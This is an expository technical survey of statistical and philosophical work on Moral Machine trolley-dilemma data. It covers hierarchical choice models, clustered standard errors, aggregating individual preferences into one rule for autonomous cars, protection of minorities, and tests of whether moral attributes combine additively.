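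The group average and the covariance matrix also need priors. Kim and colleagues drew the group average from a normal distribution centered on zero, with the same covariance matrix as the individuals. This amounts to adding one extra member whose weights are all zero. The extra member hardly matters in a large group, but in a group of four it noticeably pulls the average towards indifference.

The paper illustrates the model by fitting it to 99 randomly chosen respondents from Denmark, who had made 1,287 choices. It reports group weights, a covariance matrix, and three individual profiles that differ visibly. With 18 features, 99 people have 1,782 individual weights, more than the number of choices. The individual profiles therefore depend heavily on the group estimate, and differences between them should be tested on new choices.

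Kim and colleagues ran such a test. They took the first 13 choices of 10,000 respondents from around the world, drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight choices and predicted the last five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights for everyone, attached to the characters themselves;
- one set of weights for everyone, attached to the abstract features;
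- separate feature weights for each person, with no connection between people.

The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. The two models with shared weights also improved, but the model with unconnected individuals did not, because it does not use one respondent's choices to estimate another's weights. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the model with shared feature weights to its individual weights. But the hierarchical model also allows for correlated weights, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. Testing a version with individual weights and no correlations would have separated the two effects. The test is also fairly small, with five choices from each of 128 people, or 640 predictions. At that size, an accuracy of around 75 percent would have a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

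They also looked at response times in 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American respondents, leaving out any that took more than two minutes. For each dilemma they calculated how far the predicted probability was from one half. People answered faster when the prediction was more certain, which fits the idea that it is hard to choose between options of nearly equal value. This evidence is useful because response times played no part in the fit, but it is indirect, since dilemmas with many characters take longer to look at and may be harder to predict for other reasons.

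### Standard errors when people answer repeatedly

The standard error of 0.16 in the example applies to 200 people who each answered once. If 20 people had given ten answers each, the data would contain less information, because someone who favors the young in one dilemma tends to do so in the next.

*What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographic design, uses a common rule of thumb for this problem. Standard errors grow by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers by the same person. With a correlation of only 0.05, they grow by about 47 percent for 24 answers per person and 26 percent for 13. In the example with 20 people, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the standard error of the age weight from 0.16 to 0.27.

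The rule suits the age weight because a preference for saving the young shifts all of a person's answers in the same direction. It can be wrong for the inaction weight. If each person answers five questions in which staying saves the child and five in which swerving does, the preference for the young largely cancels out when staying is compared with swerving, and the ordinary standard error may even be too large.

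A clustered standard error deals with both cases. For each choice, the researcher multiplies the prediction error (1 or 0 for the actual choice, minus the predicted probability) by the attribute difference. The ordinary formula treats these products as independent, while the clustered formula adds them up within each respondent and treats only the respondents' totals as independent. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) describes an alternative, which is to repeatedly draw whole respondents at random with replacement, recompute the estimates from each draw and see how much they vary.

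Confidence intervals can be much too narrow if they ignore that the same person made several of the choices. In *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026), a simulation of route choices kept the number of trips at 10,000 while reducing the number of travelers. Repeated trips did not bias the estimates. But when each traveler made 20 trips, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about a third of the time, while clustered intervals, which account for repeated trips by the same traveler, did so 93 to 95 percent of the time.

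Correcting the standard errors for repeated choices by the same person makes little practical difference in the worldwide Moral Machine data, because with millions of respondents, almost any standard error is tiny. The correction matters for small countries and subgroups, where 100 choices may come from only eight people. Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model already accounts for repeated choices by giving each person separate weights.

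### One rule from many people's weights

A self-driving car needs a single rule. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed building one from Moral Machine responses by fitting weights for each respondent and averaging them. Their data contained 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 features and fitted a probit model to each person's comparisons by maximum likelihood.

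Averaging the weights makes sense if each person's value for an outcome is a weighted sum of its features, because the averaged weights then give exactly the average of everyone's values. The averaged rule therefore picks the outcome with the highest average value. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, once a single averaged model represents the population, every voting rule that meets some mild conditions would accept that outcome, so the car does not need to run a vote each time it decides. But the proof applies to the disagreement that remains in the averaged model, which is only random noise around one set of weights. It does not show that all voting rules would agree if the original 1.3 million models voted.

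To check how much is lost by averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with the results of a vote based on the individual models. In 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent of the time when there were ten. These figures measure only the averaging step. Both methods use the same fitted individual weights, so they could agree almost perfectly even if those weights misrepresent people. The researchers explain that they could not test the fitting step in the same way on real data, because nobody knows which outcome a vote among the actual respondents would have chosen.

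Noothigattu and colleagues tested their method on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned weights led to the same winner as the true weights in 84.3 percent of cases. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6 percent. The real respondents made about 14 comparisons each on 23 features. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this may be too few for accurate individual models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out across the many respondents.

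Random errors cancel when weights are averaged across people, but maximum likelihood also produces a systematic error. When a person's answers are perfectly predictable, the best-fitting weights are infinite in both logistic and probit models, so the reported values depend on where the software stops or on an added penalty. Such a person can count for far more than others in a plain average. If three people favor pedestrians with a weight of 1 and a fourth favors passengers with a weight of 4, the average favors passengers by 0.25, even though three of the four people favor pedestrians. The fourth person may feel more strongly or may only have answered more consistently. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length prevents one person from dominating in this way, but it also removes any real differences in strength of preference.

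### What averaging does to a minority

Even with weights of equal length, averaging disadvantages people who disagree with most others. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyzed a population of two groups, with complete agreement within each group, and asked how often the averaged rule sides with the minority when the groups disagree.

Suppose 70 percent of people care only about the number of lives and 30 percent only about saving the young. Their (number, youth) weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.7, 0.3). The majority and minority disagree when the larger group of characters is also the older one. If the difference in number is u and the difference in youth is v, the averaged weights give the minority's choice only when 0.3v > 0.7u, which means v must be more than about 2.33 times u.

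To turn this into a share of cases, Feffer and colleagues assume that the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of disputes that the minority wins is then the angle between the averaged weights and the majority's weights, divided by the angle between the two groups' weights. Here that is 23.2 degrees divided by 90 degrees, or 26 percent, for a group that makes up 30 percent of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart:

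| Angle between the groups' weights | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30 percent minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are illustrations, because people within real groups differ and real dilemmas are not spread evenly across all directions. Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem remains when people within a group differ.

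Whether this makes averaging unfair depends on the standard. A majority vote on each case would give this minority nothing, so averaging treats it better than the most familiar democratic method does. Under averaging, the minority also wins the cases in which it has the most at stake. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that if values are weighted sums of features, always following the averaged weights produces the greatest total value. Someone who wants the greatest total can accept that a minority wins less than its share. But this defense requires one unit of value to mean the same for everyone, and fitted weights do not guarantee that, because they also reflect how noisy each person's choices are.

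The minority does worse if people answer strategically. In the example, members of the majority don't care about age, but they could report the weights (0.90, −0.43), as if they wanted to save the old. Seventy percent of these weights plus 30 percent of (0, 1) comes to (0.63, 0), which is the rule the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. They also show that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its report. For a minority of 30 percent, a stable outcome exists if the angle between the groups' true weights is less than about 155 degrees, but not if it is larger.

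This part of the analysis assumes that people report weights directly and know roughly what others want. Visitors to the Moral Machine website answered 13 dilemmas out of curiosity and had little reason to misreport their views. Misreporting would become a practical problem if a government or a manufacturer announced that the answers would set the rules for real cars.

Feffer and colleagues discuss several alternatives. One is to take the median of each weight across the population. No individual can gain by lying, but a group acting together can. If the population consists of two groups, each with uniform weights, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another alternative is to use the weights of one person picked at random. The minority then gets its way in proportion to its size, and nobody has a reason to lie. But economists have objected that this leaves too much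 to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. Feffer and colleagues also cite work suggesting that discussion combined with voting leads to better results than voting alone.

Wojtowicz and colleagues somewhat weaken the objection to chance. They show that one fixed set of weights can give everyone the same expected benefit as the random draw, at least in the limit, if the system chooses between outcomes probabilistically instead of always taking the one with the higher value. The randomness then affects each decision separately, so no single person's views govern all of them.

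### Countries as voters

If models of individuals are too inaccurate to use as voters, models of countries can be used instead. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) fitted a separate model for each of 197 countries with more than 100 recorded samples, and one combined model to 100 samples from each country. They then ran 100 rounds of decisions, each with 100 options, in which every country's model voted for the option it rated highest.

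The combined model made the same decision as a simple count of votes in 84 percent of rounds. It mostly followed the most popular view, so using equal amounts of data from each country did not produce a proportional compromise. Chandak and colleagues also tried voting rules designed to give a group with 20 percent of the votes about 20 percent of the decisions over time. These rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries, but people can still sometimes benefit from answering dishonestly, as they can under any proportional rule in this setting. Chandak and colleagues had to select options that provoked disagreement, because countries mostly agreed about options drawn at random.

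*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* instead examines which policies a society should consent to at all. The researchers fitted each country's weights by maximum likelihood. They dropped countries that had fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios or whose model correctly predicted less than half of its own training data, leaving 137 as voters. The options were 100 randomly generated policies, each a list of 24 weights. In half of the 60 simulated elections, each country approved the 20, 30 or 40 policies that scored highest on its own weights. In the other half, it approved policies that matched its preferences in more than half of the dilemmas on which it had a strong opinion.

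The paper gives three reasons for refusing consent to a policy: too few voters approve of it, it disproportionately harms a minority, or a clearly better policy is available. To protect minorities, it gives each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block a policy if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. A group of 34 of the 137 countries, about a quarter, must prefer at least 76 of the 100 policies to the one it wants to block.

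In all 60 elections, this veto used alone let through at least one policy that most countries disapproved of. In the median election, the least popular policy to pass had the approval of only 28 percent of countries. A modified version makes a group's veto stronger when fewer voters approve of the policy. It let through no policy without majority support, and the least popular policy to pass in the median election had 61 percent approval.

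Minorities needed little extra protection in the Moral Machine elections. A plain majority threshold never allowed a policy that the proportional veto would have blocked. In elections based on a survey about kidney allocation, it did so in 37 of 60. Every Moral Machine election also included at least one policy that all 137 countries approved of, even when each country approved only its 20 favorites out of 100, so the countries' fitted weights must point in broadly similar directions. This agreement between countries can hide disagreement within them. A country whose respondents split 70 to 30 enters the election as one voter, with weights fitted to all their choices together, so a veto for countries does not protect the 30 percent.

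## Testing whether the attributes simply add up

All the methods in the last section, from individual profiles to elections between countries, rely on weighted sums. In an additive model, each attribute contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, so crossing on red counts as heavily against a child as against an adult. Agrawal and colleagues tested this assumption on 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. The additive model predicted new choices almost as well as a far more flexible model, but it made large errors in a few kinds of dilemma.

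### Accuracy on unseen dilemmas

Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to about 80 percent of the dilemmas and measured its held-out accuracy, the share of choices in the other 20 percent that it predicted correctly. They did this for five splits. Because they divided the data by dilemma and not by decision, a model could not score well by memorizing how earlier respondents had answered the same dilemma.

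The researchers started with three additive models: one with only the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing, one with only the twenty character values, and one combining all 22 weights. As a benchmark, they trained a neural network, a flexible formula with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, on the same descriptions of the dilemmas. Unlike the additive models, the network can give a girl one value when she is alone and another when an adult is with her.

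| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only (swerving, illegal crossing) | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Character values only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Combined | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Combined, plus six contrasts between groups | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Final model with interactions | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Table lookup (not held-out) | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model predicts a higher chance of "left" for a randomly picked decision to save the left side than for a randomly picked decision to save the right side. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

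The combined model's accuracy is 25.6 percentage points above the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, and the final model's is 26.8 points above it, so adding up the attributes accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement. The additive models outperformed the network on small samples, and the network overtook them only as the amount of data grew, so a researcher with a modest survey has little reason to start with a network.

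The table lookup predicts that everyone will choose whatever most respondents chose in that same dilemma. It takes the majority from the same decisions it predicts, so its 80.4 percent accuracy is not a held-out figure. If only one person answered a dilemma, the lookup is always right about it. If three people answer by tossing coins, the larger group contains 75 percent of them on average, and with a hundred people it still contains 54 percent. The true limit for new decisions is therefore probably below 80.4 percent, which would put the final model closer to it than the gap of 3.6 points suggests. The limit also applies only to models that make the same prediction for everyone. A model with separate weights for each person, like the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues, could in principle exceed it.

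### Finding what the sum leaves out

The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest errors. In the Moral Machine data, the combined model's largest error concerned a car heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 respondents let the car kill the four people, while the model predicted 11.5 percent.

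Agrawal and colleagues doubted the data, so they looked for dilemmas with the same types of people in the car's path, an equal number of pets on the other side, no crossing signal and at least fifty answers. They found 44 besides the original, and in those between 11.3 and 25.5 percent of respondents killed the humans. They concluded that the 99.4 percent was noise. A recording fault or an automated visitor would be a more natural explanation than ordinary sampling noise, which can't produce a gap this large when a share based on 649 independent answers has a standard error of at most 2 percentage points. Whatever the cause, changing the model to fit this dilemma would have made the model worse.

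The neural network had predicted 16.8 percent, in line with the similar dilemmas. This suggested a different procedure, which Agrawal and colleagues call scientific regret minimization: compare the simple model with the network's predictions instead of with the raw data. Let f be the true share of people who would make a certain choice, g the simple model's prediction, and y the observed share, which equals f plus noise with variance σ². The average squared gap between the data and the simple model is

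E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ².

Only the first term is about the model. With many thousands of dilemmas, the largest gaps will mostly be those with the largest noise. If the network predicts f̂, the gap between the network and the simple model is

E(f̂ − g)² = E[(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²].

The comparison with the network is the better guide when the last two terms together are smaller than σ². Nobody can check this directly because f is unknown. As a practical substitute, Agrawal and colleagues waited until the dataset was large enough for the network to predict better than the simple model. The method still cannot reveal an error that the network and the simple model share.

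The combined model's largest disagreements with the network were easier to interpret. They involved a human crossing on red in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In the most extreme case, 30 percent of 2,541 respondents chose to kill the human. The network predicted 27 percent and the combined model 70 percent. The combined model failed because it subtracts two fixed penalties from the human side, one for the red light and one for the swerve needed to save the human, and together these exceeded the difference in value between one human and one animal. For most respondents, the red light and the swerve evidently did not outweigh a human life.

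Agrawal and colleagues therefore added an input for dilemmas between humans and animals. The next cluster of errors involved dilemmas between the young and the old. Both contrasts were among the six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so the team added all six. In later rounds they separated children, adults and the elderly, added contrasts for pregnant women and doctors, and let each contrast depend on the signal and on the car's direction. They stopped when the model roughly matched the network, by which point it had more than 200 weights.

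An automatic search produced a slightly less accurate model than the six contrasts had. Agrawal and colleagues fitted a model with the original inputs and all their two-way and three-way combinations, 1,562 terms in the first round, and repeatedly dropped terms whose weights could plausibly be zero. After 14 rounds, 181 terms remained and accuracy was 75.8 percent. Whether a dilemma sets only humans against only animals depends on all twenty character counts at once, so no combination of two or three inputs can express it. The more accurate model relied on people to look at the errors and recognize a pattern. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a way to automate parts of this process.

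### Three interactions in new experiments

Patterns found by searching a dataset may be due to chance, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in preregistered experiments. They recruited 2,086 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and planned to analyze 1,956 after exclusions. Each participant answered 28 dilemmas: 14 that tested the three patterns, nine about passengers and pedestrians for variety, and five attention checks, in which one option saved everyone and the other killed everyone. They excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone in more than one check.

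Participants chose whether to save a dog or a person, who was either a criminal, a homeless man, an elderly man or an ordinary man. The researchers also varied the signal and the car's direction, which gave 24 dilemmas with 326 judgments each. Participants saved the criminal 63 to 78 percent of the time and the other people 79 to 91 percent. In matched dilemmas, they saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the other people, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The original Moral Machine respondents saved the criminal only 37 to 56 percent of the time.

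Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, in which criminals lose the special protection that humans have against animals. But an additive model in which criminals have a low value also predicts that people will save them less often. Separating the two explanations requires comparing choices against dogs with choices against humans. In the Moral Machine data without signals, the log-odds of saving a man over a dog are about 1.5 higher than the log-odds of saving a criminal over a dog. If values add up, people choosing directly between the man and the criminal should save the man about 82 percent of the time, apart from any effect of swerving. The experiment did not include that choice. It confirms that people are more willing to sacrifice criminals, but the evidence for an interaction comes from the model fitted to the original data, which needed a separate correction for criminals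 facing animals.

**Children crossing illegally.** The second experiment again used the choice between a child and an elderly person, with or without an ordinary adult on each side. In an additive model, the two adults cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that the adults would matter only when the child's side was crossing illegally. The experiment again had 24 dilemmas, with 489 judgments each. The table gives the share who saved the boy's side, first when he was alone and then when an adult was with him.

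| Car heading for | Boy's side crossing | Moral Machine | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | legally | 88% → 88% | 83% → 77% |
| Boy | with no signal | 83% → 80% | 77% → 75% |
| Boy | illegally | 64% → 52% | 71% → 64% |
| Elderly man | legally | 93% → 93% | 90% → 91% |
| Elderly man | with no signal | 93% → 92% | 92% → 93% |
| Elderly man | illegally | 72% → 60% | 81% → 75% |

The experimental figures here come from the paper's text. The supplement's table has the headings "with adult" and "without adult" the other way round, which would reverse the effect. The text and the Moral Machine results suggest that the table is mislabeled, but anyone who relies on this experiment should check the public data.

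The experiment only partly confirms the interaction. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons that should have shown no difference showed none. But when the car was heading for the boy, the adult's presence lowered his side's share by 6 points if they were crossing legally and by 7 if they were crossing illegally. In log-odds, the drop was slightly larger in the legal case. The results for girls were similar. The effect depended clearly on the law only when the car was heading for the elderly person. The original data show a much cleaner interaction, so it probably exists.

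**The benefit of the doubt.** The third experiment set men against women and athletes against large people. Respondents generally favor women and athletes. The prediction was that, with no signal, someone from a favored group in the car's path would be saved about as often as the average of the legal and illegal cases, while someone from the other group would be saved less often than that average. The following figures are the shares of respondents who saved the person in the car's path. This is the only reading of the supplement's tables that fits the text.

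| Person in the car's path | Experiment: no signal | Experiment: average of legal and illegal | Moral Machine: no signal | Moral Machine: average of legal and illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 55% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Man | 14% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Elderly woman | 55% | 50% | 57% | 53% |
| Elderly man | 19% | 27% | 24% | 40% |
| Male athlete | 44% | 46% | 45% | 47% |
| Large man | 15% | 27% | 18% | 37% |
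| Female athlete | 47% | 42% | 46% | 47% |
| Large woman | 16% | 26% | 20% | 38% |

All eight comparisons in the experiment came out as predicted. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is due to motivated reasoning, in which people who can't tell who is at fault assume that a person they are less inclined to save was crossing illegally.

Part of this asymmetry, however, would appear even if nothing interacted. An additive logistic model puts the case without a signal halfway between the other two in log-odds, but not in probability. Suppose that crossing legally raises the log-odds of being saved by 1.1 and crossing illegally lowers them by 1.1, roughly the general signal weight in the final model. A man with a 14 percent chance of being saved without a signal would then have a 33 percent chance when crossing legally and a 5 percent chance when crossing illegally, an average of 19 percent.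 The S-shaped curve alone therefore produces about half of the experimental gap between 14 and 25 percent. In the Moral Machine data, the same calculation turns 19 percent into 24, well below the observed 39, so an interaction is still needed there. Researchers who look for interactions in a logistic model should therefore compare log-odds rather than shares.

### What one percentage point can hide

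Moving from the combined model to the final one raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, which would be about 183,000 decisions across the whole dataset. More importantly, accuracy cannot reflect most of the effects just described. For example, 64 percent of people save the boy crossing illegally when he is alone, and 52 percent do when an adult is with him. An additive model might predict 58 percent in both cases, while a better model would predict 64 and 52. The two models would have the same accuracy because each would predict "save the boy" in both cases.

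Measures that use the predicted probabilities are more sensitive. Agrawal and colleagues also report the Akaike information criterion, which with this many decisions depends almost entirely on the probabilities a model assigned to the choices people made. If their normalized values are per decision, as their size implies, the combined model gave the recorded choice a typical probability of 59.1 percent and the final model 60.7 percent. The average gain is still small because most dilemmas do not involve the combinations that the additive model gets wrong. An overall average can hide an error of 40 points for a particular kind of dilemma, so anyone who needs correct predictions for that kind should compare its predicted and observed shares.

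More flexible models have not been much more accurate. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on decisions by Moral Machine visitors who had also filled in a survey. With about 104,000 parameters, it correctly predicted 77.1 percent of choices in 1.7 million scenarios held out from training, and larger versions reached at most 77.5 percent. These figures come from a different part of the data, so they do not show that the transformer is more accurate than the final model of Agrawal and colleagues, but they suggest that accuracy levels off in the high seventies for models given no information about the individual respondent.

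The transformer also behaves much like a sum. Goel and colleagues extracted one weight per character from the trained network and used the weighted totals to label which side of each real scenario should win. The network's choices matched 92.1 percent of these labels, compared with 77.7 percent for always picking the more common label. The remaining 8 percent must contain any interactions the network learned, along with errors in the extracted weights. Their other results are averages over artificial scenarios, so they cannot reveal interactions. For example, including a pregnant woman raises a side's predicted chance of being saved by an average of 12 points, and including a criminal lowers it by 10.

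### Rules that a sum can imitate

Good predictions do not show that people decide by adding up attributes. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. Each participant chose between two patients three times and explained each choice. The profiles gave the years of life each patient would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and serious crimes.

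Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise changed the numbers before weighing them. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Some gave each patient points, and others decided by a single feature. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models do not accurately describe such reasoning, but the rules depart from a linear model in different ways, and some are easy to accommodate.

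An additive model can represent someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents. It uses a 0/1 input for "has dependents", which contributes the same amount whatever the other features are. Two participants said that dependents matter only if the patient or the dependents are young. This is an interaction, so the model needs an extra term for the combination of dependents and age.

Ignoring small differences is harder to accommodate. One participant put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 17 and has one, and C would gain 14 and has two. Someone following this rule would choose B over A and C over B, because the years are close and the chosen patient has more dependents. But they would choose A over C, because a six-year difference is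 not close. Any model that gives each patient a value, additive or not, must get at least one of these choices wrong, because B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C.

The interviews also offer some evidence that people add up the attributes. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many picked weighting the features and adding them up as the closest to their own, although they could give only relative weights. However, people's accounts of their reasoning don't always match how they reached a choice, and earlier respondents had often answered two of the three comparisons inconsistently. Moral Machine visitors, who clicked through 13 picture puzzles, may also have decided quite differently from people discussing organ allocation with an interviewer.

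Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested how much such rules matter for prediction. They fitted separate models to each of 55 people who had made many kidney decisions in two earlier studies. Their own model learns a curve or threshold for each feature, which may depend on one other feature, then adds up the results. Its average accuracy was 90 percent in both studies, compared with 90 and 89 percent for ordinary logistic regression.

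The rule-based model correctly predicted 78 percent of one participant's choices, and logistic regression predicted 76 percent. Both identified dependents and alcohol consumption as the most important features. Only the rule-based model indicated that the difference between zero and one dependent mattered far more than the difference between one and two, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. The two-point gap in accuracy is too small to establish that this person reasoned that way, since accuracy varied by about that much or more between random splits of the data.

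Simulated decision-makers give better evidence, because Cousins and colleagues wrote the rules themselves. One rule gave a point each for more years of life gained, having any dependents, and more than six years of waiting, and then added random noise. The rule-based model recovered both thresholds and was 76 percent accurate. Logistic regression missed both thresholds, but its accuracy was only two points lower, at 74 percent.

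### Trade-offs that people resist

Leaving out an interaction can also distort the model's remaining weights. In *Taboo trade-off aversion*, Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) studied trade-offs that people might object to making at all, such as accepting more road deaths in return for lower taxes. They asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 transport plans each, which gave 1,584 choices. Each plan raised or lowered the yearly car tax by 300 euros, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

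The additive model had a weight for each of these four effects and a constant for keeping things as they were. Chorus and colleagues then added a penalty for any plan that saved money or time at the cost of more deaths or injuries. The estimated penalty was −0.44, not far from the −0.57 for a 20-minute increase in daily travel time. The evidence for the penalty is weak (standard error 0.23, two-sided p-value just above 0.05). The models with and without it had the same fit to three decimal places (0.339) after adjustment for the extra parameter.

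The other weights nevertheless changed by about 10 percent, with those for deaths and injuries becoming smaller and those for tax and time becoming larger. Avoiding one death a year is worth about 48 euros in annual tax to each car owner in the additive model, and about 39 euros in the model with the penalty. In the additive model, the weight for deaths reflected some of the resistance to the trade as well as concern for the number of deaths.

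Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, found a much larger shift in 9,912 health insurance choices by 708 Dutch respondents. Adding penalties for trading patients' lives for lower premiums improved the model's fit significantly but modestly, and it reduced the amount that people would apparently pay to save 1,000 lives from 1.98 to 0.57 euros a month. One of the three groups of respondents that the researchers identified objected to only one of the two kinds of trade-off in the study.

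But the penalty may not measure moral discomfort. The insurance policies differed only in deaths and premiums, so in any trade-off between the two, the penalty falls on the cheaper policy with more deaths. It works like a fixed bonus for the policy with fewer deaths. People who consider only which policy has fewer deaths, and not how many fewer, would produce the same pattern without finding anything taboo.

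Moral Machine dilemmas trade lives against lives. Psychologists call this a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, so these penalties don't carry over directly, but the statistical problem does. If respondents protect humans over animals almost regardless of the crossing signal, a model without an interaction between species and legality will spread that effect over the weights for species, legality and swerving.

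### Whether moral factors have to add up

Philosophers also debate addition, but their debate is about what is right rather than how people choose. *The Significance of Value Additivity* calls value additive if the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. It cites G. E. Moore's 1903 warning that some wholes do not work this way. For example, a team of mediocre footballers who cooperate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists.

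Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) applied this doubt to a common form of moral argument, in which a philosopher describes two cases that differ in only one factor and asks whether one is worse. In a famous pair by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another, with the same motive, watches his cousin drown and does nothing. Both seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

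Kagan objects that the conclusion goes beyond the two cases. The conclusion follows only if a factor that makes no difference in one setting makes none in any other, as it would if each factor added a fixed amount to the total. But one factor may change how much another matters. Suppose a person under attack can either push the attacker into a pit or fail to warn him about it. If self-defense justifies both equally, the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter here, yet it could still be decisive when the victim is an innocent bystander. Self-defense would then act more like a multiplier on that distinction than like a separate amount added to the total.

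In *Is value additive?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the unpopular view that you can always work out how good something is by adding up what each feature contributes. He assumes that some things, such as freedom from pain, are valuable in themselves. This suggests a reply to Kagan, which is that factors that seem to interact may not be the basic ones. For instance, crossing on red may matter only as a sign of blame. A child crossing alone deserves less blame than an adult for the same act, so the effect of the red light varies even if each unit of blame always counts the same. Adding up the factors could work again if blame replaced the red light.

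This reply is good only if the defender can say in advance what the basic features are. Otherwise any pattern can be written as a sum, because every combination may count as a feature of its own. For example, the final model of Agrawal and colleagues adds up more than 200 terms, many of which stand for combinations such as a car heading for an elderly person who is crossing legally. The model is therefore additive in its inputs but not in the attributes that a reader would want to interpret.

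How people choose is a separate question from this debate, and answering one does not settle the other. The Moral Machine results suggest that many respondents hold a red light against a child less when no adult is there, but they don't show whether the respondents are right to do so. Even if an additive model predicted every choice, Kagan could reply that the respondents were oversimplifying. The two questions are easy to confuse in the case of the human crossing on red and the animal crossing legally. The combined model gives the human only a 30 percent chance of being saved, but about 70 percent of respondents saved the human. That is enough to reject the model as a description of their choices. Rejecting it as a rule for cars also requires a moral reason why a person should not die for a traffic offense when the alternative is to kill an animal.

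## Reading the weights for age, fitness and number

An additive model may predict three choices in four, but readers still have to interpret its weights one at a time. For the Moral Machine, this means converting between the differences in probability that Awad and colleagues published, called average marginal component effects (AMCEs), and the log-odds used in a logistic regression.

### From an average effect to a share and a weight

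Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the AMCE in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (2014). A conjoint experiment describes each option by several attributes and assigns their values at random, so a researcher can estimate the effect of one attribute without a model of how people choose. For youth, the AMCE is

AMCE(young) = average over c of [P(spared | young, c) − P(spared | old, c)].

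Here c stands for everything else about the dilemma, including who is on the other side. Awad and colleagues entered every dilemma as two rows, one for each group, and ran a linear regression of "spared or not" on the attribute. For age, they also reweighted the observations so that dilemmas without a crossing signal, which they had deliberately shown more often, would not dominate the average.

In the dilemmas behind the main results, the two levels of a character attribute always faced each other. Exactly one group survives, so if respondents spare the younger group with probability p, they spare the older group with probability 1 − p. The AMCE is the difference between the two, 2p − 1, and therefore

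p = (1 + AMCE) / 2

log-odds = ln[(1 + AMCE) / (1 − AMCE)].

The table applies these formulas to the worldwide effects listed in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024).

| Preference | AMCE | Share of choices | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79.0% | 1.32 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% | 1.13 |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5% | 1.07 |
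| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| Female over male | 0.12 | 56.0% | 0.24 |

An effect of 0.49 means that respondents spared the younger group in about 74.5 percent of age dilemmas and the older group in about 25.5 percent, not that 49 percent of people favor the young.

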